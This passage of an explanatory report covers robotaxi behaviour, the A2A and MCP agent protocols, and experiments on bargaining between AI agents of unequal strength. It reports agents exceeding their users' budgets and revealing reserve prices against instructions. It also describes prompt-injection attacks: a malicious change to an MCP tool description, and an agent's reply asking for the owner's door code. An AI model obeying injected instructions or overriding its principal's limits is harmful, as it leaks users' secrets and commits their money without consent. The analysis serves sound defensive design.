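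This shows that the operator saw excessive caution as a problem, but not that people were exploiting it. One passenger told Bindley about sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture, and nobody there was playing chicken. Cars can also misread an offer to go first. Barry Brown and colleagues analysed videos of Waymo and Tesla cars in traffic and found that they sometimes failed to go when somebody yielded to them. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that researchers have identified this "halting problem" in other robots too.

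Some passengers expect pedestrians to hold up a robotaxi. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one user avoided robotaxis when many pedestrians were about, and also in heavy traffic for fear of getting stuck. The belief is plausible, but this account doesn't show how often pedestrians delay robotaxis.

The long gaps that help an automated car damp traffic waves also give other drivers room to cut in. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) notes that no earlier study had used a large set of recordings from ordinary traffic to directly compare the gaps drivers accept when cutting in front of automated and human-driven cars. Earlier stories of drivers bullying robotaxis therefore lacked this kind of evidence.

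Waymo's David Margines says assertiveness also makes a car "more predictable", because the car does what people expect of a driver. He had imagined that assertiveness would make the cars less safe but found that it didn't, according to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*. Waymo's crash figures are consistent with this. In December 2025 the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and by September 2026 it put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

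Those totals can't isolate the effect of assertive driving, and they don't count near misses. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A car that creeps forward close behind a pedestrian can make the crossing unpleasant even if it never hits anyone.

### Signals on the outside of the car

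A car could instead signal what it is about to do. Waymo (2024) displays icons on the sensor dome of its cars to show pedestrians that the car is yielding. Such a signal is meant to replace a human driver's nod or wave, and people nearby can read it without equipment.

Pedestrians can often manage without a visible driver. In 2016 Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume, so that the car appeared to be empty, and observed 67 people who encountered it on the street. Most interactions went smoothly. Problems arose when the car moved into the crosswalk just as somebody was about to cross, so the car's movement also served as a signal.

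Laboratory trials suggest that displays make people cross sooner and trust the car more, which is useful as long as the display is right. Anees Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people make 50 crossings each in a pedestrian simulator. In two of the crossings, the display came on but the car didn't yield. The first time this happened, 35% of participants walked into the road. For one group, the display normally came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other, a second after. The earlier display led people to cross earlier, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many people stepped out when it failed.

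A simulated car can't hurt anyone, so fewer people might step out in front of a real one, but the over-trust is still a serious objection. With the values in the earlier example, a pedestrian needs the chance of being hit to be below one in 100,000. A signal that is wrong one time in 10,000 isn't reliable enough on its own, although almost nobody would see it fail. The pedestrian still has to watch whether the car slows down, and years of correct signals will discourage that.

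A yielding signal also applies only to the car that displays it. A pedestrian who steps out in response may encounter a human driver in the next lane who has seen neither the signal nor the pedestrian. If a display identifies a car as automated, people can use it to work out which cars they can safely step in front of.

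## Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol

A pedestrian can check a car's yielding signal by watching whether the car slows down. An AI agent that uses Agent2Agent (A2A) to deal with another company's agent can judge what that agent is doing only from what it sends back. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so its model, memory, tools and plans stay private.

### What each protocol connects

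The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects an agent to tools. A program called an MCP server offers tools and data, such as a spare-parts search. An MCP client inside the AI application passes the language model's requests to the server and returns the results. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand a whole task to another, which decides how to do it.

Booking a dishwasher repair can involve both protocols. The owner's personal agent uses MCP to read the owner's calendar, then A2A to request a repair visit from the manufacturer's agent. The manufacturer's agent may use MCP to check its stock of pumps and its technicians' diaries, but the personal agent does not see these checks.

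### Booking with a current agent

Suppose the manufacturer's agent uses A2A 1.0, which appeared in March 2026, and the owner wants to approve the price before anyone commits to it. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The personal agent downloads the manufacturer's Agent Card from a fixed location on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, its login methods and the addresses where it accepts requests, in order of preference. A2A defines the card but no standard directory of cards, so the personal agent has to find out some other way which companies repair dishwashers.
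2. The personal agent logs in with one of the methods on the card. With OAuth, for example, the owner signs in on the manufacturer's own page and the agent gets a token instead of the password. The agent has to obtain its credentials outside A2A, and the manufacturer decides what they allow it to do.
3. The personal agent sends a message describing the fault and the days that suit the owner. A message can contain text, files or structured data. The core protocol has no standard fields for faults, appointments or prices, so the agents have to interpret each other's wording or agree on an extension.
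4. The manufacturer's agent creates a task with its own ID. It needs the serial number, so it sets the task to "input required", and the personal agent replies using the same ID.
5. The manufacturer's agent quotes $180 and sets the task to "authorisation required". A2A specifies how to pause the task, but not how the owner approves the price.
6. After the owner approves, the manufacturer's agent books the visit, sets the task to "completed" and returns the booking as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output. Agents must not rely on messages to deliver critical information, so the date and the price belong in the artifact.

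"Completed" is only the manufacturer's agent's own report. Nothing in A2A checks that a technician has the visit in the diary.

A2A has eight working task states, plus a technical placeholder for "unspecified".

| State | Meaning for the repair | What the personal agent can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted | The manufacturer has the request | Wait or cancel |
| Working | Its agent is looking for a slot | Wait or cancel |
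| Input required | It needs the serial number | Reply, then wait |
| Authorisation required | It needs approval of the price | Ask the owner, negotiate or refuse |
| Completed | It reports a booking | Read the artifact |
| Failed | It could not finish | Start a new task or go elsewhere |
| Cancelled | The task stopped early | Start a new task or go elsewhere |
| Rejected | It declined the job | Go elsewhere |

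### Waiting for the owner and for lost replies

The A2A Protocol specification lists human approval before a destructive action as one use of the authorisation state. The manufacturer's agent should normally receive the approval through a separate secure channel. For example, the manufacturer could send a link to a page where the owner signs in and confirms the $180. Its agent can then continue without waiting for another message from the personal agent.

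It could also use "input required" and ask whether $180 is acceptable. The personal agent might agree within a second, and the manufacturer couldn't tell whether the owner had seen the price. The specification doesn't define which state to use for a quote or how much an agent may agree to on its owner's behalf.

Approval can pass through several agents. If the owner's household agent has delegated the booking to a specialist agent, the specialist can pause its task and pass the approval request up to the household agent. Sending a credential back down the chain would expose it to every agent on the way, so the specification recommends making it usable only by the agent that requested it.

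If the owner takes three hours to answer, a personal agent that checks the task once a minute will send 180 requests. It can instead keep a connection open or register an address for notifications, if the manufacturer supports these options. The specification is inconsistent about when the first request should return. One passage requires it to return immediately, but another makes it wait by default until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare (2026), in the developer's guide *A2A v1.0*, treats waiting as the default and suspects it is the cause when requests time out.

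A lost reply causes more trouble in A2A than in ETSI's lane-change protocol, where a car that gets no answer keeps to its safe plan. Suppose the manufacturer's agent creates the task but its reply never arrives. If the personal agent sends the request again, it may book two technicians, because A2A allows agents to detect duplicate messages but doesn't require them to. A careful agent would first ask for a list of its existing tasks, an operation that version 1.0 added. A2A also doesn't guarantee that an attempt to cancel the second visit would succeed.

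### Booking with an older agent

The owner also wants a quote from a local dealer, whose agent still uses A2A 0.3, released in July 2025. Version 1.0 changed the format of the card and the messages.

| | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's address | One address on the card | A list of addresses, each with a protocol version |
| Text in a message | A `text` field and the label `kind: text` | A `text` field |
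| File in a message | A `file` field and the label `kind: file` | A `raw` or `url` field |
| Task state | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |

Software that handles only one format can misread the other without reporting an error. Suppose the dealer's agent sends a short text and a PDF with the terms of the quote, and the personal agent's software can read only 1.0. The 1.0 specification recommends ignoring unrecognised fields. The software can read the text because both versions have a `text` field, but it may drop the PDF, which is in a `file` field that 1.0 doesn't have. The owner might then approve the price without seeing the terms. If the personal agent also failed to recognise the old spelling of "input required", each agent could wait for the other.

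Developers can avoid most of these problems by using A2A's official software development kits (SDKs), which translate between versions. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* tested six combinations of clients, which send tasks, and servers, which carry them out.

| | 0.3 server | 1.0 server, compatibility off | 1.0 server, compatibility on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 client | Works | Fails | Works |
| 1.0 client | Works | Works | Works |

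The owner's request to the dealer is the bottom-left combination, so it should work. In the one failure, the old client looked for the server's address where 0.3 cards have it, didn't find it, and stopped before sending a message. A crash like this is at least easy to notice.

The test agent only returned a fixed greeting, so the results are good evidence that the SDKs can find each other and exchange text, but they don't cover files, long tasks or pauses for approval. Translation also can't supply features that the older version lacks. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, a client that lost its task IDs before version 1.0 had lost the work. So if the dealer's first reply goes missing, the personal agent can't look up the task and may have to phone.

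### The migration rules

A 1.0 client must state its protocol version in every request, and a server must treat a request with no version as 0.3. A server that doesn't support the requested version must return an error. A company can serve both kinds of client by listing both versions on its card and, if it uses the Python SDK, turning on a compatibility setting. That setting is off by default, so a company that upgrades without turning it on can no longer serve its older clients.

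A description of a talk by two A2A maintainers at AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe presents this approach as an alternative to a "forced cutover". Supporting two versions of A2A is much cheaper than supporting two kinds of car radio, because the second version needs only software. But no one has the FCC's power to set an end date, so agents could keep using version 0.3 for years. *A2A Protocol*, documentation from the AI company Vectara, still describes version 0.3 cards and messages.

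The SDKs didn't change over together either. The JavaScript SDK reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification. Quarkus, a Java software project, announced that the first 1.0 release of the Java SDK would deliberately drop support for 0.3, and later announced a release that restored that support. Saved copies of cards cause further delays. Google's Gemini Enterprise keeps its own copy of each registered card, so a company that adds a version has to update that copy too. Even the 1.0 specification contains an example response with a task state in the old spelling.

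### Booking through a web form

The independent repair firm has no Agent Card, so A2A doesn't apply. The personal agent has to open the firm's website and fill in the form as a person would. This fault isn't on the form's list, so the agent chooses "other" and explains the problem in the comments box, if there is one. It also has to do much of what A2A would have done for it.

| What A2A provides | What the personal agent does instead |
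| --- | --- |
| A list of skills | Works out from the website whether the firm repairs this make |
| A task ID | Saves the confirmation page and the time of the request |
| A pause for authorisation | Stops before submitting anything that commits the owner to a fee |
| An artifact | Watches the owner's email for an offer |
| A rejection | Decides how long to wait before trying another firm |

The approval step needs the most care. Submitting a form may mean accepting a call-out charge set out in the small print, and the agent will receive no task state that flags the charge. The safest rule is to request a quote if the form allows it, and otherwise to show the owner the completed form before sending it. If the firm emails a price of $150 the next day, the agent can ask the owner again.

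A developer could wrap the form in an MCP tool so that agents wouldn't have to work through the page each time. The tool would still offer only the form's options, and somebody would have to repair it whenever the firm changed its website.

### Graded permissions

The company must also allow the agent to fill in a form, as Muse's users found at Amazon. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* says that a company usually either blocks the agent or lets it sign in as the user and do anything the user can. The protocol, "Poppy" for short, offers levels of access in between. Its example is a hotel, but the same levels would suit a repair firm.

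| Permission | Hotel | Repair firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | No agents allowed | No agents allowed |
| Any agent | Search for rooms | See fees and free slots |
| After the user signs in | See reservations | See past repairs and the warranty |
| With the user's approval | Book a room | Book a visit for $180 |
| Full access | Act as the user | Act as the user |

A company publishes a file that tells agents how to sign in and whether to use its website, its programming interfaces or its own agent. One session can cover all three. The user normally signs in on the company's page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes or both. In conversations, each side declares whether a person or an AI is speaking. This would help with the approval of the $180, although the declaration is only as reliable as the software that makes it.

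A2A leaves permissions entirely to each server, which makes it more flexible but gives companies less guidance. Poppy's permissions are easier for an owner to understand, but the basic split between viewing and changing is coarse. Permission to make changes might cover both moving an appointment and accepting a price, so a company would still need to ask for approval of a particular amount.

Poppy also works better with older equipment, because a company can start with its existing website. The repair firm would still need to provide session and sign-in services as well as the file. The protocol's published example uses version 0.1, and the companies in its examples are fictional.

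### What an Agent Card proves

An agent's operator writes its card, including the list of skills. Some entries are easy to check. For instance, if the card doesn't declare support for notifications, the agent must return an error when a client asks for them. A skill, by contrast, is just a name, a description, and some tags and examples. Ghumare notes that other agents read this list to decide where to send work, and that the examples are "closer to product copy than to documentation". The manufacturer's card could advertise same-week repairs when every technician is busy until next month.

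SemiAIM's intersection manager also relies on what cars declare, but it reserves more space for a car with less precise control. A2A has no similar allowance for an agent that performs its tasks poorly.

A company can sign its card. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, explains that anyone who can replace a card can direct requests to another address or remove a login requirement. The signature proves that the card hasn't changed since the holder of the key signed it. It works like the signature on a V2V message, except that the software first puts the card's contents into a standard order.

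The client still has to know who owns the key. A signature can include the location of the public key, so an attacker who replaces the whole card could sign the new one and point to their own key. A client can guard against this by accepting only keys it already trusts or keys that come from the company's website.

Signing a card and checking its signature are both optional. Signatures therefore help only when the company and the client both use them, just as a V2V warning works only when both cars have radios.

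A valid signature doesn't show whether the agent can arrange a repair. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from the API directory APIs.io, grades cards against the 1.0 specification and counts 258 conformant ones among 421 providers, or 61%. Its page description says that most published cards are not A2A, which doesn't fit that count unless the count left out many cards. The grades measure only whether a card follows the specification, so a conformant card can still describe a useless agent.

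Checking an agent's answers is also difficult. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the cloud data company Eon report that A2A didn't carry enough information about an answer's source for a second person to check it. It also didn't carry the identity of the person asking, though the engineers would choose A2A again. A personal agent has to judge competence from other evidence, such as reviews or its own earlier bookings.

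### Optional clauses in MCP

MCP gives its implementers a great deal of choice, and *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, March 2026) argues that this creates security holes. The researchers counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 version of MCP. Only 59 (21.5%) are unconditional requirements, while 78 apply only under certain conditions and 138 are recommendations or options. The researchers attribute this mix to MCP's aim of working with many kinds of agents.

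Their main example is a clause saying that a server should notify clients when its list of tools changes. The TypeScript SDK sent this notification. The Python SDK had a function for sending it, but adding or changing a tool didn't trigger the function.

In the repair example, the manufacturer's agent might look up available repair slots through a scheduling company's MCP server. The manufacturer reviews the tool's description and approves it. The scheduling company, or someone who has broken into its server, then adds a malicious instruction to the description. The language model reads the new text, but the manufacturer's software receives no signal to review the tool again.

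A notification is a weak defence against this attack because a malicious server can fail to send one. The client would be safer comparing each tool description with the approved version, because that check doesn't rely on the server to report changes.

To find other gaps, Yang and colleagues extracted the function calls and their conditions from ten official SDKs, then had a language model judge whether each SDK implemented each clause. It flagged 1,270 omissions, about 46% of all SDK-clause pairs. Human experts checked 20 flagged clauses in each SDK and confirmed 86% as real omissions, from 65% in Python to 100% in Swift.

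The claim that these omissions are dangerous is less well supported. A second model-based step classified 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as potential risks, so it filtered out almost nothing. The response from MCP's maintainers is better evidence. They acknowledged 20 of the researchers' 26 reports and gave five high priority. But 20 of the 26 concerned the Python SDK, so they provide little evidence about the other nine SDKs.

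The study's counts also cast doubt on its explanation. Across the ten SDKs, the tool flagged as missing 47% of unconditional requirements (275 of 590) and 46% of optional or conditional clauses (995 of 2,160). If those figures are right, developers skipped unconditional requirements about as often as the other clauses, and making more clauses mandatory would not have been enough. Testing whether SDKs follow the rules seems more promising, and MCP's maintainers have invited the researchers to contribute their tool to such tests.

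### Governance and adoption in late 2026

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects, that June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) says the move protects A2A from control by a single vendor. It also reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that cloud providers including Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built-in support for it.

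Firms can back a protocol without using it. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. Both firms would therefore use it in just 10 of the 231 possible pairs, or 4%. This is a rough guide at best, because the result depends on the firms sampled, and a firm that uses A2A internally may not accept tasks from outsiders.

A2A is also easiest to adopt within one company. Eon put three specialist parts of its own assistant behind the protocol, so it didn't need to wait for another company to adopt it, just as a delivery company can fit radios to every van at one depot. A personal agent looking for a repair firm, however, has to work with whatever each firm already has.

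*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists more than half a dozen competing or overlapping protocols besides A2A and MCP. One of them, Agentic Resource Discovery, appeared in summer 2026 and deals with how agents find services, which A2A leaves largely open. Branscombe points out that whoever controls discovery can influence which services are easy to find. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, calls the situation an early "land grab".

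Large companies can support several protocols and drop the ones that fail. The repair firm with the web form would have to pay a developer to add each one, and it has little reason to while most of its customers can still fill in the form.

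## Bargaining between stronger and weaker AI agents

Even if two agents follow A2A fully and neither lies, one owner can still get a poor deal. A2A carries offers and acceptances, but it doesn't make the agents equally good at bargaining.

### Dividing the gains from a deal

Suppose the independent repair firm now has an agent too. The firm won't do the job for less than $60, the dishwasher's owner won't pay more than $100, and neither agent knows the other side's limit. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal. The $40 difference is the surplus, the total gain, which the price splits between them. At $90, the firm gets $30 of it (75%) and the owner gets $10 (25%).

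| Price | Firm's gain | Owner's gain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $55 | −$5 | $45 | Breaks the firm's limit |
| $80 | $20 | $20 | Even split |
| $90 | $30 | $10 | Within both limits, but uneven |
| $105 | $45 | −$5 | Breaks the owner's limit |

A deal at $55 or $105 is unsafe because one agent has broken its principal's limit. The deal at $90 is safe but may be unfair. People can reasonably disagree about that, because the firm may be fully booked and have good reason to hold out. The deal seems most unfair if the owner would have paid $80 with a better agent, since the extra $10 then has nothing to do with the repair.

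Researchers mostly measure each side's share of the surplus, how often negotiations end in agreement, and how often agents break limits or instructions. The share can mislead on its own. A firm's agent that insists on $95 gets 88% of the surplus when it succeeds, but if half of its negotiations fail, it earns an average of $17.50 per customer, less than the $20 it would earn by always settling at $80. Percentages of the price can mislead too, because a customer who pays $90 instead of $80 pays only 12.5% more but gains half as much.

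### Weak buyers and weak sellers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller's agent also knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent knew its user's budget. Both had instructions to get the best price they could and to refuse any deal outside their limit. Every model bargained with every other in both roles, for up to 30 rounds.

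To estimate the cost of a weak agent, Zhu and colleagues used 39 cases in which every pairing they compared reached a deal. In the baseline pairing, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models they tested, bargained on both sides.

| Weaker model | Price it paid when buying from DeepSeek-R1 | Price it received when selling to DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1% | −14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.1% | −7.6% |
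| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1% | −6.9% |

The extra 2% is large relative to the discounts the agents negotiated. GPT-3.5 got 3.0% off the retail price, about half the 6.1% that DeepSeek-R1 got from the same seller. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' losses as lost profit, but the figures compare what buyers paid, so they understate the fall in profit. If an item costs the seller $80 and its price drops from $100 to $86, revenue falls by 14% and profit by 70%.

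The average payment in these cases was about $1.4 million, so the figures reflect homes far more than phones. They are good evidence that the side with the weaker agent loses, but not of how much an ordinary shopper would lose.

Buyers' agents sometimes went over budget, at rates from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for a $1,000 iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall, but it still broke its budget 2.7% of the time, several times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

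Agents often lost money by revealing too much. Some buyers disclosed a generous budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price above retail. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on three small OpenAI models also often disclosed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions. If the repair firm's agent mentions the $60, the owner's agent has little reason to offer $80.

### Newer models

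Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A buyer and a seller bargained over quantity and payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The prompts told agents to refuse any deal that would lose them money, but no outside software checked whether they did.

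When each model bargained with a copy of itself, one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between mid-range models and none between the strongest. Nearly all the losses came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the test that don't reason through a problem before answering.

Better models therefore made far fewer unsafe deals, but the split of the surplus still depended on which side had the better model. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2% of the surplus. When they swapped roles, the buyer got 52.3%. At those shares, the dishwasher would sell for about $86 and $79 respectively, both well within the limits.

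Capability alone doesn't predict which agent gets the better deal. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the flagships of the other two companies, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9%. Qwen3-Max was also the seller in all three loss-making deals among the 1,440 negotiations between rival flagships. More information doesn't guarantee a better deal either. When Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*) told agents what the other side valued, the agents understood this accurately but didn't reliably use it to get better terms. The opening offers largely decided the outcome.

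The principal's settings also matter. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting, and the more patient side usually got more. All the factors in their analysis together explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and they attribute 90% of that explained variation to these settings.

### Anthropic's employee market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents of unequal capability trade real people's belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then traded on the company's Slack without consulting them again.

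Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees honored the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and exchanged the goods.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus charged $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. An item would sell for about $5 more with an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer than with a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer, a difference of a quarter of the $20 average price. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic notes that the estimates could be too high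 if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

Twenty-eight participants had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. They ranked the results without knowing which model had acted for them, and 17 preferred Opus's results while 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time if people had no preference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

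A test with 28 people can easily miss a modest preference. Still, few of them probably noticed that they could have got a better deal, because an owner who pays $90 for the repair can see a gain of $10, but not that the firm would have accepted $60. The trial is evidence of unfair outcomes but says little about unsafe ones, although one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

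Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference after controlling for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. By contrast, MIT Sloan reports that warmth and dominance were consistently associated with results in a large competition between AI negotiators. The findings may differ because of how the agents were instructed. Liang and Xu describe the competition's entrants as prompt engineers, while Anthropic's employees gave their agents instructions in an interview of less than ten minutes.

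### When the fastest offer wins

A firm can also lose because its agent or clerk is slow. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and services, received structured offers and paid for one. The study compared how well different models served customers, but did not test strong agents against weak ones.

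When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Qwen3-14B did badly, sometimes stopping before it had paid and sometimes buying without comparing anything. Even good models did worse with longer lists of businesses. Going from three search results to a hundred cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

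Every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was 4.5 times in the mildest case they describe. These figures don't measure how much money customers lost, but the loss could be large. If the manufacturer's agent offers a repair at $95 within seconds and the independent firm's clerk replies the next day with $75, an owner whose agent takes the first offer gains $5 instead of $25, and the independent firm loses the job.

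### People bargaining with agents

People who haggle directly with an agent can be the stronger side. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), participants bargained with a language model over a car with a price range of $10,000 to $50,000. About a quarter failed to get below the midpoint of $30,000, but about a tenth got below the $10,000 minimum. One got the car for nothing, and another got the seller to agree to a negative price, in effect paying to have the car removed from the lot.

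Newer comparisons find that people and language models differ less in their total gains than in their tactics. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared them in the same trading game. People made concessions out of fairness, while the models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Neither group's total is a demanding standard. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a finding that groups of people trading coloured chips achieved an average of 54% of the possible gain.

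People also treat an AI differently when they know it is one. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had participants divide 100 points with another person or with a GPT agent, and each rejected offer reduced the value of the points. Participants offered more to people than to the agent. They were more willing to accept an unfair offer from the agent if its earnings might go to another participant. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, call the wider evidence mixed, with some studies finding that people bargain with AI much as they do with each other.

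### Disclosing the model

If people can't tell that they have the weaker agent, someone could inform them. Anthropic withheld this information until after its survey, and none of the other experiments tested whether disclosure improves deals.

Telling the other side is riskier. A strong agent that knew its opponent's model could push harder against a weak one, just as pedestrians could take advantage of a car they recognise as automated. An agent that reveals it is an AI may also get lower offers from people, as Fu and colleagues found. A model's name isn't a reliable guide to how it bargains, since a buyer who expected a flagship to bargain hard would have been wrong about Qwen3-Max. Telling only the agent's own principal avoids the first two problems, but the principal then has to pay for a better agent or accept the disadvantage.

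### Fixed offer formats

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested formats designed to be sent inside A2A messages. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, one agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a combined 400 points. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but yields only 300, or 75% of the optimum.

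The agents either talked freely, used a fixed format for offers, or used the format with a checker that stopped messages that broke the rules. These are the average shares of the optimum they reached over 30 trials, counting failed negotiations as zero:

| Model | Free conversation | Fixed format | Format and checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

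With the fixed format, every negotiation ended in a deal. Part of the smaller model's gain comes from a measurement error, because the software missed at least two agreements in free conversation. In the deals the software did count, the smaller model's score rose only from 75.3% to 75.8%, about the same as an agent that splits everything evenly. The larger model's score rose from 76.1% to 83.5%.

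The results table covers each model separately and includes no pairing of a strong agent with a weak one, so it can't show whether a format protects the weaker side. Other results suggest that a format may only move the advantage from one side to the other. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% between two GPT-5-mini agents, while outcomes for Google's two stronger models shifted towards the seller. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bargained with AI suppliers. When the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and could exchange only structured offers, the suppliers got higher prices.

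### Hard limits outside the agent

Zhu and colleagues put the budget in the prompt, where the agent could ignore it. A payment system that refuses anything above $500 would have blocked the $900 iPhone purchase even if the agent had agreed to it. The same kind of rule would have kept the 2023 car seller above $10,000. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Liang and Xu tested such limits, which Liang and Xu deliberately left out to see how the models behaved without help. But limits would catch the breaches that both studies recorded, which makes them the best-supported remedy for unsafe deals.

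Some limits are harder to write than a price cap. Liang and Xu analysed 138 loss-making errors. In 29, sellers accepted less than their costs, which simple arithmetic would catch. In the other 109, buyers paid more than they could expect to earn from the goods, so catching these errors would require a forecast of demand. A cap on each purchase also wouldn't stop an agent that keeps buying, as Qwen3-14B did. That would require a cap on total spending too.

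The main objection to a spending limit is that it doesn't make the price fair. With a cap of $100, the payment system approves the repair at $90 or at $99. The cap could help indirectly if the agent never learns it. The owner could tell the agent only to aim for $75, so that it has no maximum to reveal. But the agent may then turn down a deal at $90 that the owner would have accepted.

### Cooling-off periods and mediators

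None of these experiments included a cooling-off period in which the principal could cancel. Such a period would have let the employee with two snowboards back out, but it would do less about the price gaps, since Anthropic's participants rated the deals as equally fair even when they had time to look at them. It would also require the repair firm to hold a technician's slot that the owner might give up, and an agent could book three firms and cancel two. A delay before accepting seems more useful, because it would give the clerk with the $75 offer time to reply.

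A neutral mediator could go further and set the price. Suppose each side privately submits its limit and the mediator chooses the midpoint. With honest limits of $60 and $100, the price is $80. But if the owner's agent claims a maximum of $80, the price drops to $70. If the firm's agent also claims a minimum of $90, there is no deal and both sides lose. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both limits are private and a worthwhile trade isn't certain, no voluntary scheme can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

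Albayaydh and Zhao's checker is the nearest thing to a mediator in these experiments, though it only enforces the rules and doesn't propose terms. It made the smaller model's results much more consistent. The improvement for the larger model was small enough to be due to chance.

They also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which makes bidding one's true value the best strategy. The item was worth 90 to one bidder and 65 and 40 to the others. In the 90-value role, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The bidder who valued the item most still won every time. But with a rival bidding 80, a bid of 75 would have missed a profitable purchase, and with a rival bidding 95, a bid of 100 would have meant paying 95 for an item worth 90. Rules that reward honest bidding therefore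 don't fully protect an agent too weak to follow the best strategy.

Mediation also works only if both sides take part. A firm whose agent can usually get $90 has no reason to accept a mediator that would set the price at $80, unless the marketplace requires it.

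## Messages from untrustworthy AI agents

A payment cap limits what an agent can spend, but it doesn't stop another agent's message from changing what the agent tries to do. Suppose a personal agent asks a repair firm's agent for a quote, and the reply contains a price, a date and an instruction to send the owner's door code. The price and date are data, but the personal agent's language model receives all three as text, next to the owner's request. If the model follows the instruction, the attack is a prompt injection.

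*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) describes an agent's action as *y* = *F*(*q*, *C*), where *q* is the user's request, *C* is outside content, and *F* is the model that processes both. Such an agent is "honest but vulnerable" in that it doesn't mean to work against its user but can mistake outside content for instructions. A V2V message consists of fixed numeric fields, so a false one can mislead a car about a position or speed but can't give it a new goal.

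The sender may also be honest. If the firm's agent copied the sentence from a web page without noticing it, the message would still carry the firm's valid signature.

### How often injected messages succeed

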